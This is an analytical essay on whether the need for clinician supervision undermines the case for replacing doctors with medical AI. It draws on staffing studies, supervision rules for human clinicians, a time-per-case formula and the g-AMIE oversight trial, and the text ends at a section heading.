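# Does the Need for Human Supervision Defeat the Case for Replacing Doctors with AI?

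## The argument and the terms it depends on

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of the work of diagnosing or treating patients. Older systems read scans or move the urgent ones to the top of a radiologist's list. Newer ones use large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can hold a conversation. These systems can question a patient, propose a diagnosis and draft a prescription. Hospitals mostly use medical AI under a doctor's supervision. In radiology, the doctor sees the software's marks on the image, accepts or rejects them, and signs the report.

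Some physicians and investors want AI to go much further and take over work that doctors now do, on the grounds that care would then cost less, reach more people or simply be better. Critics have a short answer: if a doctor has to watch the machine, the machine has not replaced the doctor. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A qualified clinician must supervise medical AI.
2. Supervision takes a clinician.
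3. Replacing clinicians means needing none.
4. So medical AI does not replace clinicians.
5. So the case for replacing clinicians fails.

Few people state the argument this baldly, but *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It reviews the literature up to September 2025 and lists the continuing need for clinician oversight among the major obstacles to replacing physicians. The others are poor performance on cases unlike the training data, the inability to physically examine patients, made-up information presented confidently, and unsettled legal liability. The paper concludes that AI will augment physicians over the next five to ten years, not replace them. Oversight may not be a separate obstacle, though, because hospitals want it largely to deal with the errors and liability already on the list.

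### The missing premise

Full replacement means that an AI system does all of a doctor's work in some role, and no clinician takes part in individual cases. Under this definition, step 4 follows, because a clinician who has to look at the cases is taking part in them. Anyone who promises a clinic without doctors but plans for a doctor to sign each prescription has contradicted themselves.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4 without a further premise, that the benefits people want from replacement come only with full replacement. Cost depends on how many paid clinician hours go into each patient, and that number can fall a long way without reaching zero. Similarly, a supermarket that has one attendant watching eight self-checkout tills still saves money on cashiers. Access depends on much the same quantity, since a town with one doctor and a long queue gains if that doctor can treat more patients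 in a day. Whether care improves depends on how well the doctor and the AI do together, compared with the doctor alone.

The premise could still be true of particular kinds of work. If a doctor has to take the whole history again before approving the AI's diagnosis, the doctor saves no time. If a prescription sits in a queue until a doctor logs on in the morning, the patient has not gained much access to care. Whether the premise holds for a given task has to be measured.

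The premise is still intuitively appealing. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) asked twenty people in the UK, most from minority or marginalised groups, about medical AI. One participant said they would worry about a system that made decisions without human oversight, then added, "but that is the point of having the system, not so?" The researchers chose participants for range, so the remark doesn't show how many people think this way, but it illustrates the difficulty well. Needing supervision defeats the system's purpose if that purpose was to work without people, but may matter very little if the purpose was to shorten queues.

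### What "must" means

Step 1 sounds like a single claim, but people who assert it can mean quite different things by "must".

They may mean that the system makes errors too often to run unsupervised. That claim is about one system doing one task, and testing can overturn it. Even the American Medical Association (AMA), the main national body of American doctors and a firm defender of supervision, allows for this. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, a news item for Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the association's new framework for agentic AI (systems that carry out a series of actions on their own) requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence. That requirement makes sense only if some amount of evidence would be enough.

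Or they may mean that the law requires a clinician. US liability rules generally assume that a physician who uses AI still exercises independent judgment, as eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* points out. Legislators can change such rules, and some are trying. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution put to the AMA's private practice section, lists several attempts: a bill in the US House of Representatives on letting AI prescribe drugs, a Utah pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, and a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group, for an "autonomous artificial intelligence provider". Tyroch wanted the AMA to draft opposing legislation, including a ban on independent licences for AI.

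The remaining possibility is that patients or doctors will not accept anything else. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked whether someone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room, and doubted it. His question is about what people want, so it would still matter somewhat even if the model were excellent at treating chest pain. eMarketer reports that in a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, 99% of respondents thought physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Physicians have a stake in the outcome, but a health system that needs their cooperation still has to take their views into account.

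These requirements won't necessarily end at the same time. An AI that renews prescriptions might match doctors in testing years before a legislature drops the rule that a doctor must sign, and until then the doctor would sign only because the law required it. A state in a hurry to cut costs could drop the rule before anyone had tested the AI. Patients might keep asking for a doctor long after the AI has matched doctors and the law has changed, or they might get so used to chatbots that they stop asking well before either happens.

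So the premise must specify when human supervision is needed and for which tasks. Whyte limits the claim to the present: "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop." Even if that is true in 2026, it may not be true in 2030. Some of the people whom Townsend and colleagues questioned distinguished between tasks. One wanted a human in the loop at all times in critical fields such as healthcare, for accountability and understanding of context, but would let automated systems run by themselves where less was at stake. Another thought AI could make some individual decisions with no oversight.

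### Forms of supervision

Like "must", "supervision" can mean several things. Suppose a woman has run out of the blood-pressure medicine she has taken for six years, and her readings are steady. An AI system checks her record, asks about side effects and finds no reason to refuse a renewal.

Under prior approval, a clinician must read the renewal and agree to it before it goes ahead. People often call this having a "human in the loop". If the AI has missed a kidney problem, the clinician has a chance to notice before the patient takes another dose. But the patient has to wait, and somebody has to read every case. DAISY, a prototype for emergency departments that Townsend and colleagues described to their participants, works this way. Patients enter their symptoms on a tablet, medical devices measure temperature and blood pressure, and the software suggests possible conditions and further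 tests. A practitioner then approves, amends or rejects the findings.

Under after-the-fact review, the pharmacy receives the renewal at once and a clinician reads it later, perhaps that evening. This is one form of what engineers call a human "on the loop". A mistake reaches the woman before the clinician sees it, and the clinician can only cut it short by phoning her. That delay may be tolerable for a blood-pressure pill, but it would make the review useless for a drug that acts within minutes.

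The clinician might instead read a random sample, say one renewal in twenty. Most likely, nobody would read this woman's. Sampling would protect her mainly through other people's cases, because if the sample reveals several missed kidney problems, the clinic can correct the system before her next renewal.

In the loosest form of supervision, nobody reads individual prescription renewals. A team tracks overall figures, such as how often the AI refuses, how many patients complain, and how many end up in hospital with side effects, and can switch the system off if these figures worsen.

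Any of these arrangements can include escalation, in which the AI hands a case to a clinician, who then deals with it in full. If the woman mentions that she has been fainting, the AI should hand her case to a doctor, however the clinic checks routine renewals.

An autonomous AI is one whose decisions take effect without a clinician's approval of the individual case. By that definition, the renewal system under after-the-fact review is both autonomous and supervised, even though a clinician reads everything it does. If a clinic monitors only totals and its system never escalates, no clinician takes part in any case, which is full replacement even though the system is still supervised. Step 4 therefore holds only where supervision involves individual patients. Most people who make the argument surely mean that kind of supervision, though they seldom say so.

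The AMA does more or less specify the kind of supervision it wants. Under the standing policy that Tyroch reprinted, a qualified human should "with few exceptions" be in the loop for medical decisions, able to intervene or override, and the physician's judgment should enter earlier as the potential for harm grows. That is close to prior approval. The qualified human must be a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. A nurse or a pharmacist would not qualify, even for the blood-pressure renewal, which rules out one obvious way to make supervision cheaper.

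"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning in American billing, which can mislead. The AMA, which maintains the codes doctors use to charge for services, sorts medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Its *Appendix S* (2025) classes work as autonomous when the machine interprets data and reaches clinically meaningful conclusions with no physician involved at the time. Software that reads an image can therefore count as autonomous even if a physician makes every treatment decision.

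### Tasks and jobs

A family doctor's job consists of many tasks, such as renewing prescriptions, along with responsibility for how they fit together. In task replacement, AI takes over one part of a doctor's work, and it can do so completely without replacing the whole job. Obuchowicz and colleagues base their review on this distinction between tasks and jobs. They think AI can take on narrow, standardised work, such as detecting lesions or drafting documents, under human oversight. To replace a physician, AI would have to perform autonomously across the whole of practice, including physical examination, procedures, ethical judgment and legal accountability, and they hold that current systems cannot do this.

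The AMA adopts a version of the same distinction in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which states, "The objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today." It lists five responsibilities that endure: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading the evolution of practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. Advancing the profession, and much of leading the evolution of practice, happen away from any particular patient. They are reasons to have a medical profession, but they do little to show that a doctor must review each renewal of a blood-pressure prescription.

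The distinction between performing a medical task and practising medicine can be abused. In the interview with Owens, Whyte asked whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine, and thought it was not. That is reasonable for one test, but if every task AI learns is then said never to have been real medicine, no evidence could ever count in favour of replacement. Mesko was more careful in a clarification added to *5 Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Won’t Replace Physicians* in November 2026. Mesko accepts that AI already does some work once reserved for doctors, and asks who takes clinical responsibility for it and where human judgment is still needed.

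Advocates of replacement can also misuse it by counting tasks. An AI that does nine of a doctor's ten tasks has not removed nine-tenths of the need for doctors if the tenth task takes up most of the day, or if a doctor has to check the other nine.

### Three positions

The official view of American medical organisations is that AI assists and a physician stays in charge. The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress this assistive role, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. In June 2026 its delegates voted to seek laws under which autonomous and semiautonomous tools would work only at the direction of the treating physician, according to Henry, in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. They also asked for a study of how such systems might be regulated and licensed. By November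 the AMA's position was that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, had recommended in ACP (2024) that AI keep to a supportive role in clinical decisions. In its 2026 ethics paper, the ACP argues that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic alliance, as summarised in Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). Better software would not obviously remove these objections, so supervision based on them can fairly be called "permanent". The word fits the AMA's position less well, given the "few exceptions" in its policy and its talk of authority that AI can earn.

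Others accept that a doctor must supervise the AI but deny that much follows from this. They think supervised deployment, in which AI does clinical work while a clinician approves, reviews or samples it, is already a large gain, because one doctor can look after many more patients. They reject the argument's missing premise and can accept the rest. They can also agree with the medical organisations about who should be in charge, since the ACP's president said in ACP (2024) that AI could help with clinician shortages and burnout. But their position requires that checking take much less time than doing the work, and that the checker catch enough of the mistakes to be worth having.

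A third group disputes the first premise. They expect AI to become better than doctors at some tasks, and argue that doctors who can overrule it will then change right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and former White House adviser, and co-authors made this case in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. If they are right, the rule that "a clinician must supervise" will begin to harm patients rather than protect them, at different times for different tasks. As Owens reports it, their forecast covers only cognitive work, such as diagnosis and the choice of treatment, in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

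## How much of a doctor's time supervision takes

The claim that supervised AI is still a large gain is a claim about minutes. Suppose an AI system questions the patient, reaches a diagnosis and drafts a treatment plan. A doctor reviews some of its cases and takes over others entirely. The doctor's average time per case is then:

doctor minutes per case = q·v + e·t

Here q is the share of cases the doctor reviews, v is the minutes a review takes, e is the share of cases the AI escalates, and t is the minutes a full consultation takes. Dividing t by the result gives the gain, which is the number of patients the doctor can cover in the time one would take without AI.

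### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A full consultation takes 15 minutes, a review takes 3, and the AI escalates one case in ten.

| Arrangement | Doctor minutes per case | Patients in an eight-hour day | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor works without AI | 15 | 32 | 1 |
| Doctor reviews every case | 4.5 | 107 | 3.3 times |
| Doctor reviews one case in ten | 1.8 | 267 | 8.3 times |
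| Doctor reviews nothing and sees only escalated cases | 1.5 | 320 | 10 times |

A doctor who reviews every case spends 3 minutes on each, plus an average of 1.5 minutes per case on the patients the AI hands over. In a day, that adds up to more than five hours of reviewing and about eleven full consultations. The work may be unpleasant, but the doctor can cover more than three times as many patients as they could by giving each one a full consultation.

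If the doctor reviews only one case in ten, escalated patients take up most of the day. Dropping review altogether then adds fairly little, because a doctor who still has to see a tenth of the patients can't cover more than ten times as many as they could without the AI. Halving the escalation rate to 5% while still reviewing one case in ten would help more, because the doctor would spend just over a minute per case and cover about 14 times as many patients. So a hospital that already reviews only a sample of cases should probably worry more about how often its AI escalates.

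The example overstates the gain because the AI will tend to escalate the difficult patients, who take longer than average. If these patients need 25 minutes each, the gain falls to 2.7 times when the doctor reviews every case, and to 6 times with no review.

The length of each review matters most when a doctor has to review every case. If 10% of cases are escalated, reviews of 13.5 minutes each use up all the time the AI saves, and with longer reviews doctors spend more time than they would without the AI. The argument against replacement is therefore strongest where a doctor has to redo the AI's work to check it.

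The same formula applies to advocates' forecasts. *Will AI Replace Doctors?* (Battelle, 2025) reports that the technology investor Vinod Khosla predicted AI would let doctors extend their care five to ten times over. With a 15-minute consultation, a fivefold gain leaves 3 minutes of doctor time per patient. Reviewing every case for 3 minutes would use all of that time, leaving none for patients the AI escalates. To reach Khosla's range, doctors would therefore have to review cases very quickly or review only some of them.

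Doctors are unsure whether AI will save them more time than it takes up. Grosser, Düvel and colleagues reviewed seven interview and survey studies in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (2025). Participants in all seven expected AI to make work more efficient, but in three they also feared extra work entering data, fixing errors and training both staff and software. Only one of the seven studies had set out to recruit people with experience of medical AI, so these views are mostly guesses. Trials of AI consultations have since measured review times directly.

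### Which decisions are quick to check

A doctor can check a decision quickly when all the information behind it is visible and a mistake would be easy to spot. For example, to check the renewal of a blood-pressure prescription, the doctor needs the recent readings, the kidney results, the list of other medicines and the patient's answers about side effects, which all fit on one screen.

Checking is slow when the likely mistake is an omission. Suppose an AI interviews a patient with headaches and never asks about fainting. The transcript will look complete. A doctor reading it might think of the missing question, but would have to contact the patient to get the answer, which turns the review into a consultation. Scans have the same problem. A radiologist can look directly at a spot that software marks as suspicious, but making sure that an image reported as clear really is clear requires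 searching the whole image, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

American rules on trainee doctors make similar distinctions. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays a senior doctor for a trainee's work only if the senior doctor supervises it. Under eCFR's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*, the supervision required varies with the task. In surgery, the senior doctor must be present for the critical parts but can be elsewhere while the trainee opens and closes the patient. When a trainee looks inside the body with an endoscope, a tube that carries a camera, the senior doctor must be there for the entire viewing. The rules contain no explanation for this, but a senior doctor who relied on the trainee's report would not learn about a growth that the trainee had missed.

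For simpler outpatient visits, Medicare lets trainees with more than six months' experience see patients alone. The senior doctor reviews the history, examination, diagnosis and tests during the visit or immediately afterwards, and may direct no more than four trainees at once, with no other duties during that time. If four trainees each saw a patient every 20 minutes, the senior doctor would have 5 minutes per patient. These are payment rules, not measurements, but they suggest that the people who set them thought that what a supervisor can safely skip depends heavily on the task.

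### Doctors who supervise other clinicians

Medicine has long stretched doctors by putting less expensively trained people under them, so there is some evidence on how far this can go.

Physician assistants examine, diagnose and prescribe, traditionally under a doctor's supervision. On 1 January 2026, California raised the number that one physician may supervise at a time from four to eight, according to the California Physician Assistant Board's *Insider* (2026). The physician must be available for consultation while the assistants treat patients, but a phone or electronic link is enough, as Mondaq's *AB 1501 Becomes Law* explains. If all eight saw a patient every 15 minutes, the physician would have less than two minutes for each patient. A physician could hardly approve every decision at that rate, so the law mostly ensures that assistants can escalate cases by calling someone. Kansas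 went further and abolished its limit in April 2026, according to AAPA's *Kansas Moves from ‘Supervision’ to ‘Collaboration and Closer to an Optimal Practice* (2026).

The same Medicare rules are much stricter for anaesthesia. An anaesthesiologist may direct up to four operations at once while nurse anaesthetists or others stay with the patients. For every patient, the anaesthesiologist must do seven things, including examining the patient beforehand, prescribing the anaesthetic plan, taking part in its most demanding stages and checking in often. They must also stay physically present in case of an emergency, and can't take on other work that would interfere. Beyond four operations, Medicare classes the work as "medical supervision" instead of "medical direction", according to *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from Noridian, a company that handles Medicare claims.

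The formula leaves out the time a doctor must stay present between reviews. An anaesthesiologist waiting for an emergency can't see patients in a clinic, even when there is nothing to review. An AI whose decisions need an answer within minutes would keep a doctor waiting in the same way, and a small clinic might not have enough patients to fill the time between reviews. Prescription renewals don't require this because they can wait until the doctor has a free half-hour.

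Four operations at once may already be too many for one anaesthesiologist to supervise. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) used the records of 578,815 patients who had major surgery in 23 US hospitals, and matched patients with similar health, operations and hospitals. Where the anaesthesiologist covered between one and two overlapping operations on average, 5.06% of patients died within 30 days or had a major complication, compared with 5.25% for two to three operations and 5.75% for three to four. That is about seven more patients per thousand at the highest ratio than at the lowest, all within the limit that Medicare permits. Matching can't remove every difference between a calm day and an overstretched one, so the ratio may not explain the whole increase.

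*The impact of an anesthesia residency teaching service on anesthesia-controlled time* is at most weak evidence against this. Across 15,084 operations, it found no significant differences in complications or deaths between anaesthesiologists working alone and trainees, nurse anaesthetists and assistants working under an anaesthesiologist's supervision. But it did not examine how many operations each supervisor was covering. With so few cases, it could also easily have missed a difference of seven in a thousand.

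People have long disputed whether supervision in anaesthesia is worth its cost. *Integration of advanced practice providers into the Israeli healthcare system* cites a 2010 economic assessment that found nurse anaesthetists were more cost-effective working independently than under supervision. One would expect this result if supervision cost a lot and prevented little harm, though the later figures on staffing suggest it does prevent some.

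### What happens without the supervisor

The best evidence on removing the doctor comes from nurse practitioners, nurses with extra training that lets them diagnose and prescribe. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, allowed nurse practitioners to practise without a doctor's supervision. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied 1.1 million visits to the agency's emergency departments. Nurse practitioners usually get the healthier patients, so a simple comparison would overstate their performance. Chan and Chen therefore compared patients who came to the same department at similar times, but when more or fewer nurse practitioners happened to be on duty.

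Nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer, and their emergency care cost 7% more. They also had a 20% higher rate of preventable hospital stays over the next 30 days. The study found no significant effect on deaths. Nurse practitioners earned half as much as physicians, but having them treat a quarter of emergency patients would cost the system a net $129 million a year, because spending on care would rise by $197 million, more than the savings on wages.

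*Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* reports that the Emergency Nurses Association objected to the study's methods and said the study played down the value of nurses' work. Both the association and physicians who cite the study have an obvious interest in its findings. The comparison by arrival time addresses the most obvious flaw, the difference in patients.

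The cost result is the most useful part for AI because the formula counts only the doctor's minutes. An AI that saves ten minutes but orders an unnecessary scan probably costs more than it saves, and a cautious AI might order many of them. The net cost also depends heavily on the type of case. When Chan and Chen assigned nurse practitioners the least complex quarter of cases, the net cost was only about a fifth of what it was for the same share of cases at average complexity.

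Substitutes for doctors have done better in other settings. Butler, Kirwan and colleagues (2026), in *Substitution of nurses for physicians in the hospital setting*, found little to no difference between care led by nurses and care led by doctors. Their review covered 82 randomised studies with more than 28,000 patients in 20 countries, according to CNSA's *Nurses match doctors in delivering hospital care*. Many of the nurses specialised in one field, such as diabetes or rheumatology, and their work was probably more predictable than an emergency department's. In veterans' primary care, Currie and Zhang (2022) found some evidence that nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than physicians, though they warned that the nurses who become primary care providers may be unusual. Chan and Chen point out that doctors still had to supervise most of those clinicians at the time. Primary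 care and emergency medicine differ in too many other ways to conclude that supervision explains why the two studies of veterans had different results.

### Where the comparison fails

Responsibility is one difference between an AI system and a human assistant that affects how much supervision is worth. A physician assistant holds a licence and can lose it. In Kansas, assistants with 4,000 clinical hours now "collaborate" with a physician instead of working under supervision, and AAPA describes them as responsible for the care they give. An AI can't take on that responsibility, however many hours it works. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, asked whether it is fair to make a physician the human in the loop when a system is right 20 times in a row and then wrong, since the physician is the one patients will sue. Bob Wachter, who runs the department of medicine at the University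 of California, San Francisco, recounted her question in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). A doctor in that position has a reason to review slowly, which raises v, or to take over doubtful cases, which raises e.

Physician assistants differ in their education and bad habits, so they also make different mistakes. Chan and Chen found that performance varied far more within each profession than between the average nurse practitioner and the average physician, so much that the nurse practitioner did better in 38% of random pairs. A supervisor of people therefore has to learn whom to watch. Eight clinics that use the same AI may all make the same mistake, which is harder to notice because no colleague does the work differently.

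If one AI misses the same kidney problem in every clinic, the harm can grow quickly before anyone notices. But a supervisor who reviews a few hundred of its cases also learns about all the others, whereas reviewing one assistant's notes reveals nothing about the work of other assistants. Once someone finds the fault, a single correction can fix it everywhere. So reviewing a sample makes more sense for AI than for people, provided the sample is large enough to include the rare cases where the AI fails.

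The permitted ratios don't carry over directly to AI either. Limiting a doctor to supervising four or eight assistants also limits the number of patients, because each assistant can see only so many in a day. One AI system can handle thousands, so a rule that a doctor may supervise "one AI" wouldn't effectively limit the number of patients. A useful rule would have to cap the number of cases per doctor per hour or set a minimum time for each review.

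### When the alternative is no doctor

The comparison above, between supervised AI and a doctor's own care, is the wrong one for the many patients who won't see a doctor at all.

*Pediatric Surgery and Anesthesia in Low-Middle Income Countries* cites a study of 13 French-speaking countries in sub-Saharan Africa, which had one anaesthesiologist for every 800,000 people and one anaesthetic nurse for every 100,000, or eight nurses to each anaesthesiologist. Under Medicare's limit of four, half the nurses would have to stop work even if every anaesthesiologist spent the whole day directing them. In practice, up to half of the nurses work without medical supervision, so enforcing a strict supervision rule there would mostly lead to cancelled operations.

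*Anaesthesia care providers employed in humanitarian settings by Médecins Sans Frontières* covers 173,084 operations that the aid organisation carried out in such places over ten years. In projects where physicians led the anaesthesia, 0.3% of patients died during surgery. In projects led by nurse anaesthetists, 0.2% died in conflict zones and 0.1% elsewhere. Where providers with no certificate led, in projects with about 25,000 operations, the corresponding rates were 0.3% and 0.2%. Care without a physician in the lead can therefore be far better than none, since a woman in obstructed labour who can't have a caesarean may well die. The rates don't show that nurses are safer than physicians, because physician-led projects did more trauma surgery and nurse-led ones more caesareans.

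The argument from shortage has limits, though. The paper on children's surgery also attributes many unnecessary deaths around operations to the lack of trained staff, so a poor substitute still does damage. And if an AI can't manage a tenth of its patients in a district with no doctor, there is nobody to refer them to. The other nine-tenths may still be much better off, but the patients the AI can't manage are often the sickest.

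In richer countries, the alternative to supervised AI is usually a long wait. In *As a family doc, I'm not ready to surrender*, McCormick (2026), an American family doctor, wrote in December that the next free in-person appointment was three to four months away. This is only one practice, but Chan and Chen report that demand for care in the US has outstripped the supply of physicians, even though there is now about one nurse practitioner for every three physicians. McCormick recalls medical school teachers warning against primary care because nurse practitioners and physician assistants would take it over. A fair test for McCormick's patients would compare supervised AI this week with a doctor in the spring. For some conditions, such as a mole that might be cancer, the delay could do more harm than a moderately worse clinician.

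Butler and colleagues point out that training more nurses to fill the gap takes staff from a profession that is often short-staffed in hospitals too. Using AI avoids this, unless health systems take nurses off the wards to supervise it.

### The argument from cost

Wachter told Walker and Gorenstein (2026), in *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’*, that American healthcare has answered every problem for 20 years by hiring. It hired nurse practitioners when primary care became impossible, and hospitals now employ hundreds of people to handle billing because it grew more complicated. Wachter thinks health systems can no longer afford so many staff, and often can't find them.

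The largest saving he describes comes from administration and has little to do with doctors. He cites estimates that 30% of costs are administrative, and imagines AI removing a third of that, or a tenth of all spending. He expects AI to replace no doctors or nurses in the next five to ten years, partly because nobody knows how to bill, or whom to sue, if a doctor hasn't signed the note. His hospital can't hire even radiologists fast enough, though he considers them among the most exposed to AI.

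Wachter does think AI will take over the everyday management of cholesterol, diabetes and blood pressure, perhaps with a doctor on hand for complex patients. In the formula, q would be near zero and e would be small. He told Tradeoffs, the podcast that broadcast the interview, that care might end up in tiers, like seats on an aeroplane. Most people would get safe, convenient and rather impersonal care from AI, and those who could pay more would see a person. He defends this on the grounds that many Americans with poor insurance can't see a primary care doctor now and end up in the emergency room. That defence holds only if the cheaper tier is good enough and its patients had no doctor before. If an insurer moved people who already had a doctor into the AI tier, the comparison with untreated patients would no longer apply to them.

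### Where the saved time goes

Even if supervising AI takes little time, the hospital decides how to use the time that AI saves. Wachter gives the example of AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes. In one study, scribes cut documentation time by about 5 to 10%. He doubts that patients or insurers will pay less as a result. A hospital with thin margins will probably keep the savings or add one patient a day to each doctor's schedule.

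Seeing an extra patient still shortens the queue, but it may not reduce spending. Axios' *Future of Health Care* describes a report which projects that AI will at first make American healthcare more expensive, by producing more diagnoses and more demand for treatment. Under that projection, the cumulative increase reaches $5.9 trillion by the late 2030s, and costs fall only once insurers tie payment to patients' results. A forecast that far ahead rests mostly on assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. If patients can easily ask an AI about every ache, they will report more of them, and some will lead to unnecessary scans and prescriptions.

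Higher quotas are a more direct threat to supervision. In the worked example, a doctor who reviews every case can cover 107 patients a day. If managers raise the target to 160, the doctor has 3 minutes per patient. Escalated cases still take up half of that, which leaves a minute and a half for each review. The arrangement is still formally prior approval, and the doctor still signs everything, but each case gets half the attention it did before. California likewise gave supervisors no extra hours when it doubled the number of physician assistants a doctor may supervise. The anaesthesia figures suggest that dividing a supervisor's attention among more cases can hurt patients even when everyone follows the rules.

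## Trials in which doctors approve an AI's consultations

The worked example above assumed that a doctor could review an AI's consultation in a fifth of the time it takes to hold one. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) timed doctors' reviews and found that they took about three-fifths as long as holding a consultation. The doctors were reviewing consultations by g-AMIE, a version of Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which interviews patients by text chat.

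g-AMIE (the "g" stands for "guardrailed") may question a patient freely, but it may not give individual medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. Only a doctor can release such advice, so the advice needs prior approval. The doctor doesn't have to be present during the chat and can review a batch of cases later in the day.

### How g-AMIE works

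The conversation has three phases. g-AMIE first asks about the main complaint, the symptoms and the patient's medical, family and social history. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises what the patient has said, invites corrections, and explains that a doctor will see the transcript.

A second program, the guardrail agent, screens every reply before it reaches the patient. If the reply contains individual advice, the agent tries up to three times to rewrite it. Patients do push for answers, and when one asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

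A third program writes a SOAP note, a medical record with four standard sections: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses, with reasons) and plan (tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up). It writes the first two sections, uses them to work out the assessment and plan, and then drafts a message to the patient in plain language.

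The overseeing doctor sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side on a screen that ten practising doctors helped to design. The doctor can edit the note and the message, and then either send the message or, if the information isn't good enough, ask for a follow-up consultation.

### The simulated consultations

The researchers tested the system on 60 invented cases with actors as patients. Half the cases involved conditions that British guidance expects physician associates to handle, and half involved conditions it doesn't. An actor played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each human group had 20 clinicians, who also worked by text chat under the same ban on individual advice and wrote their own notes and patient messages.

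Another 20 primary care doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, then acted as overseers. They didn't know whether a person or a machine had taken the history, and the researchers told them to work as if they were responsible for the patient. Nineteen other doctors rated the results before and after the overseers edited them.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
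|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the chat | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged the overseen consultation favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

An automated grader running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same language model as g-AMIE, produced the figures for correct diagnoses. This could have favoured the AI, but the human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses. They found that g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the case writers had listed, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the human groups. Its notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the clinicians' notes did. In one case it overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

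The comparison is unfair to the clinicians, as the researchers acknowledge. Doctors learn to think towards a diagnosis as they ask questions, and they are used to telling patients what they think. None of the clinicians had trained to work under the trial's rules. One broke them by telling a pregnant patient who took epilepsy medicine that they would order blood tests, which would be normal in an ordinary clinic. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, warn that the design probably underestimates clinicians significantly and that nobody should conclude from it that g-AMIE is better than they are. The 60 cases also don't represent an ordinary clinic's patients, and the patients were played by actors over text chat, so nobody could examine them.

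### What the overseers' approval was worth

The overseers approved g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases, but the independent raters thought the overseer had made the right decision in only half of the cases. In 43.3%, they thought the overseer should have edited the message differently. A high approval rate therefore shows that doctors were willing to sign off on the advice, but it is much weaker evidence that the advice was right.

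The overseers judged that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed clinically significant changes, most often in the plan, where they added missing tests or sent the patient for more urgent care. The researchers concluded from reading the edits that the overseers also reliably corrected invented details. Yet the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four cases and made them worse in 13. The overseers' edits to the human clinicians' notes generally improved the diagnoses.

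This result is weaker evidence against supervision than it looks. Where g-AMIE's first draft was good, editing could worsen it more than improve it, so some decline would appear by chance. Doctors also disagree, so a rater's preference for the original doesn't prove that the edit was a mistake. Edits to g-AMIE's follow-up plans tended to help, but overall Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of diagnoses or plans after editing, which is disappointing for a safeguard that took most of the doctors' time.

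### How much time g-AMIE saved

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time a doctor needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. The overseers asked for a follow-up consultation in four of the 60 cases, or 6.7%. If a full consultation takes 15 minutes, the formula from the previous section gives 9 minutes for the review plus an average of 1 minute for follow-ups. A doctor could then cover 48 patients in an eight-hour day instead of 32, or 1.5 times as many.

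That would help a clinic with a long queue, but it is far less than the fivefold gain Khosla predicted. The 60% figure may also be too high. It comes from comparing doctors in two different studies, and the consultations in both were typed, which is probably slower than talking. A doctor who can talk to the patient directly would have less to gain from reviewing a transcript.

Reviews will probably also get faster. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' notes, so overseers spent slightly more time on them, and many edits just cut text. Seven overseers said in interviews afterwards that the editing was mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at the same time. Shorter notes and some practice would make this easier. The seven also wanted to phone the patient or order a test, but they could only approve the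 message or ask for another visit.

The study is evidence of a modest gain from supervised deployment in simulation. It measured ratings and time, but not patient outcomes, because the patients were actors.

### AMIE with real patients

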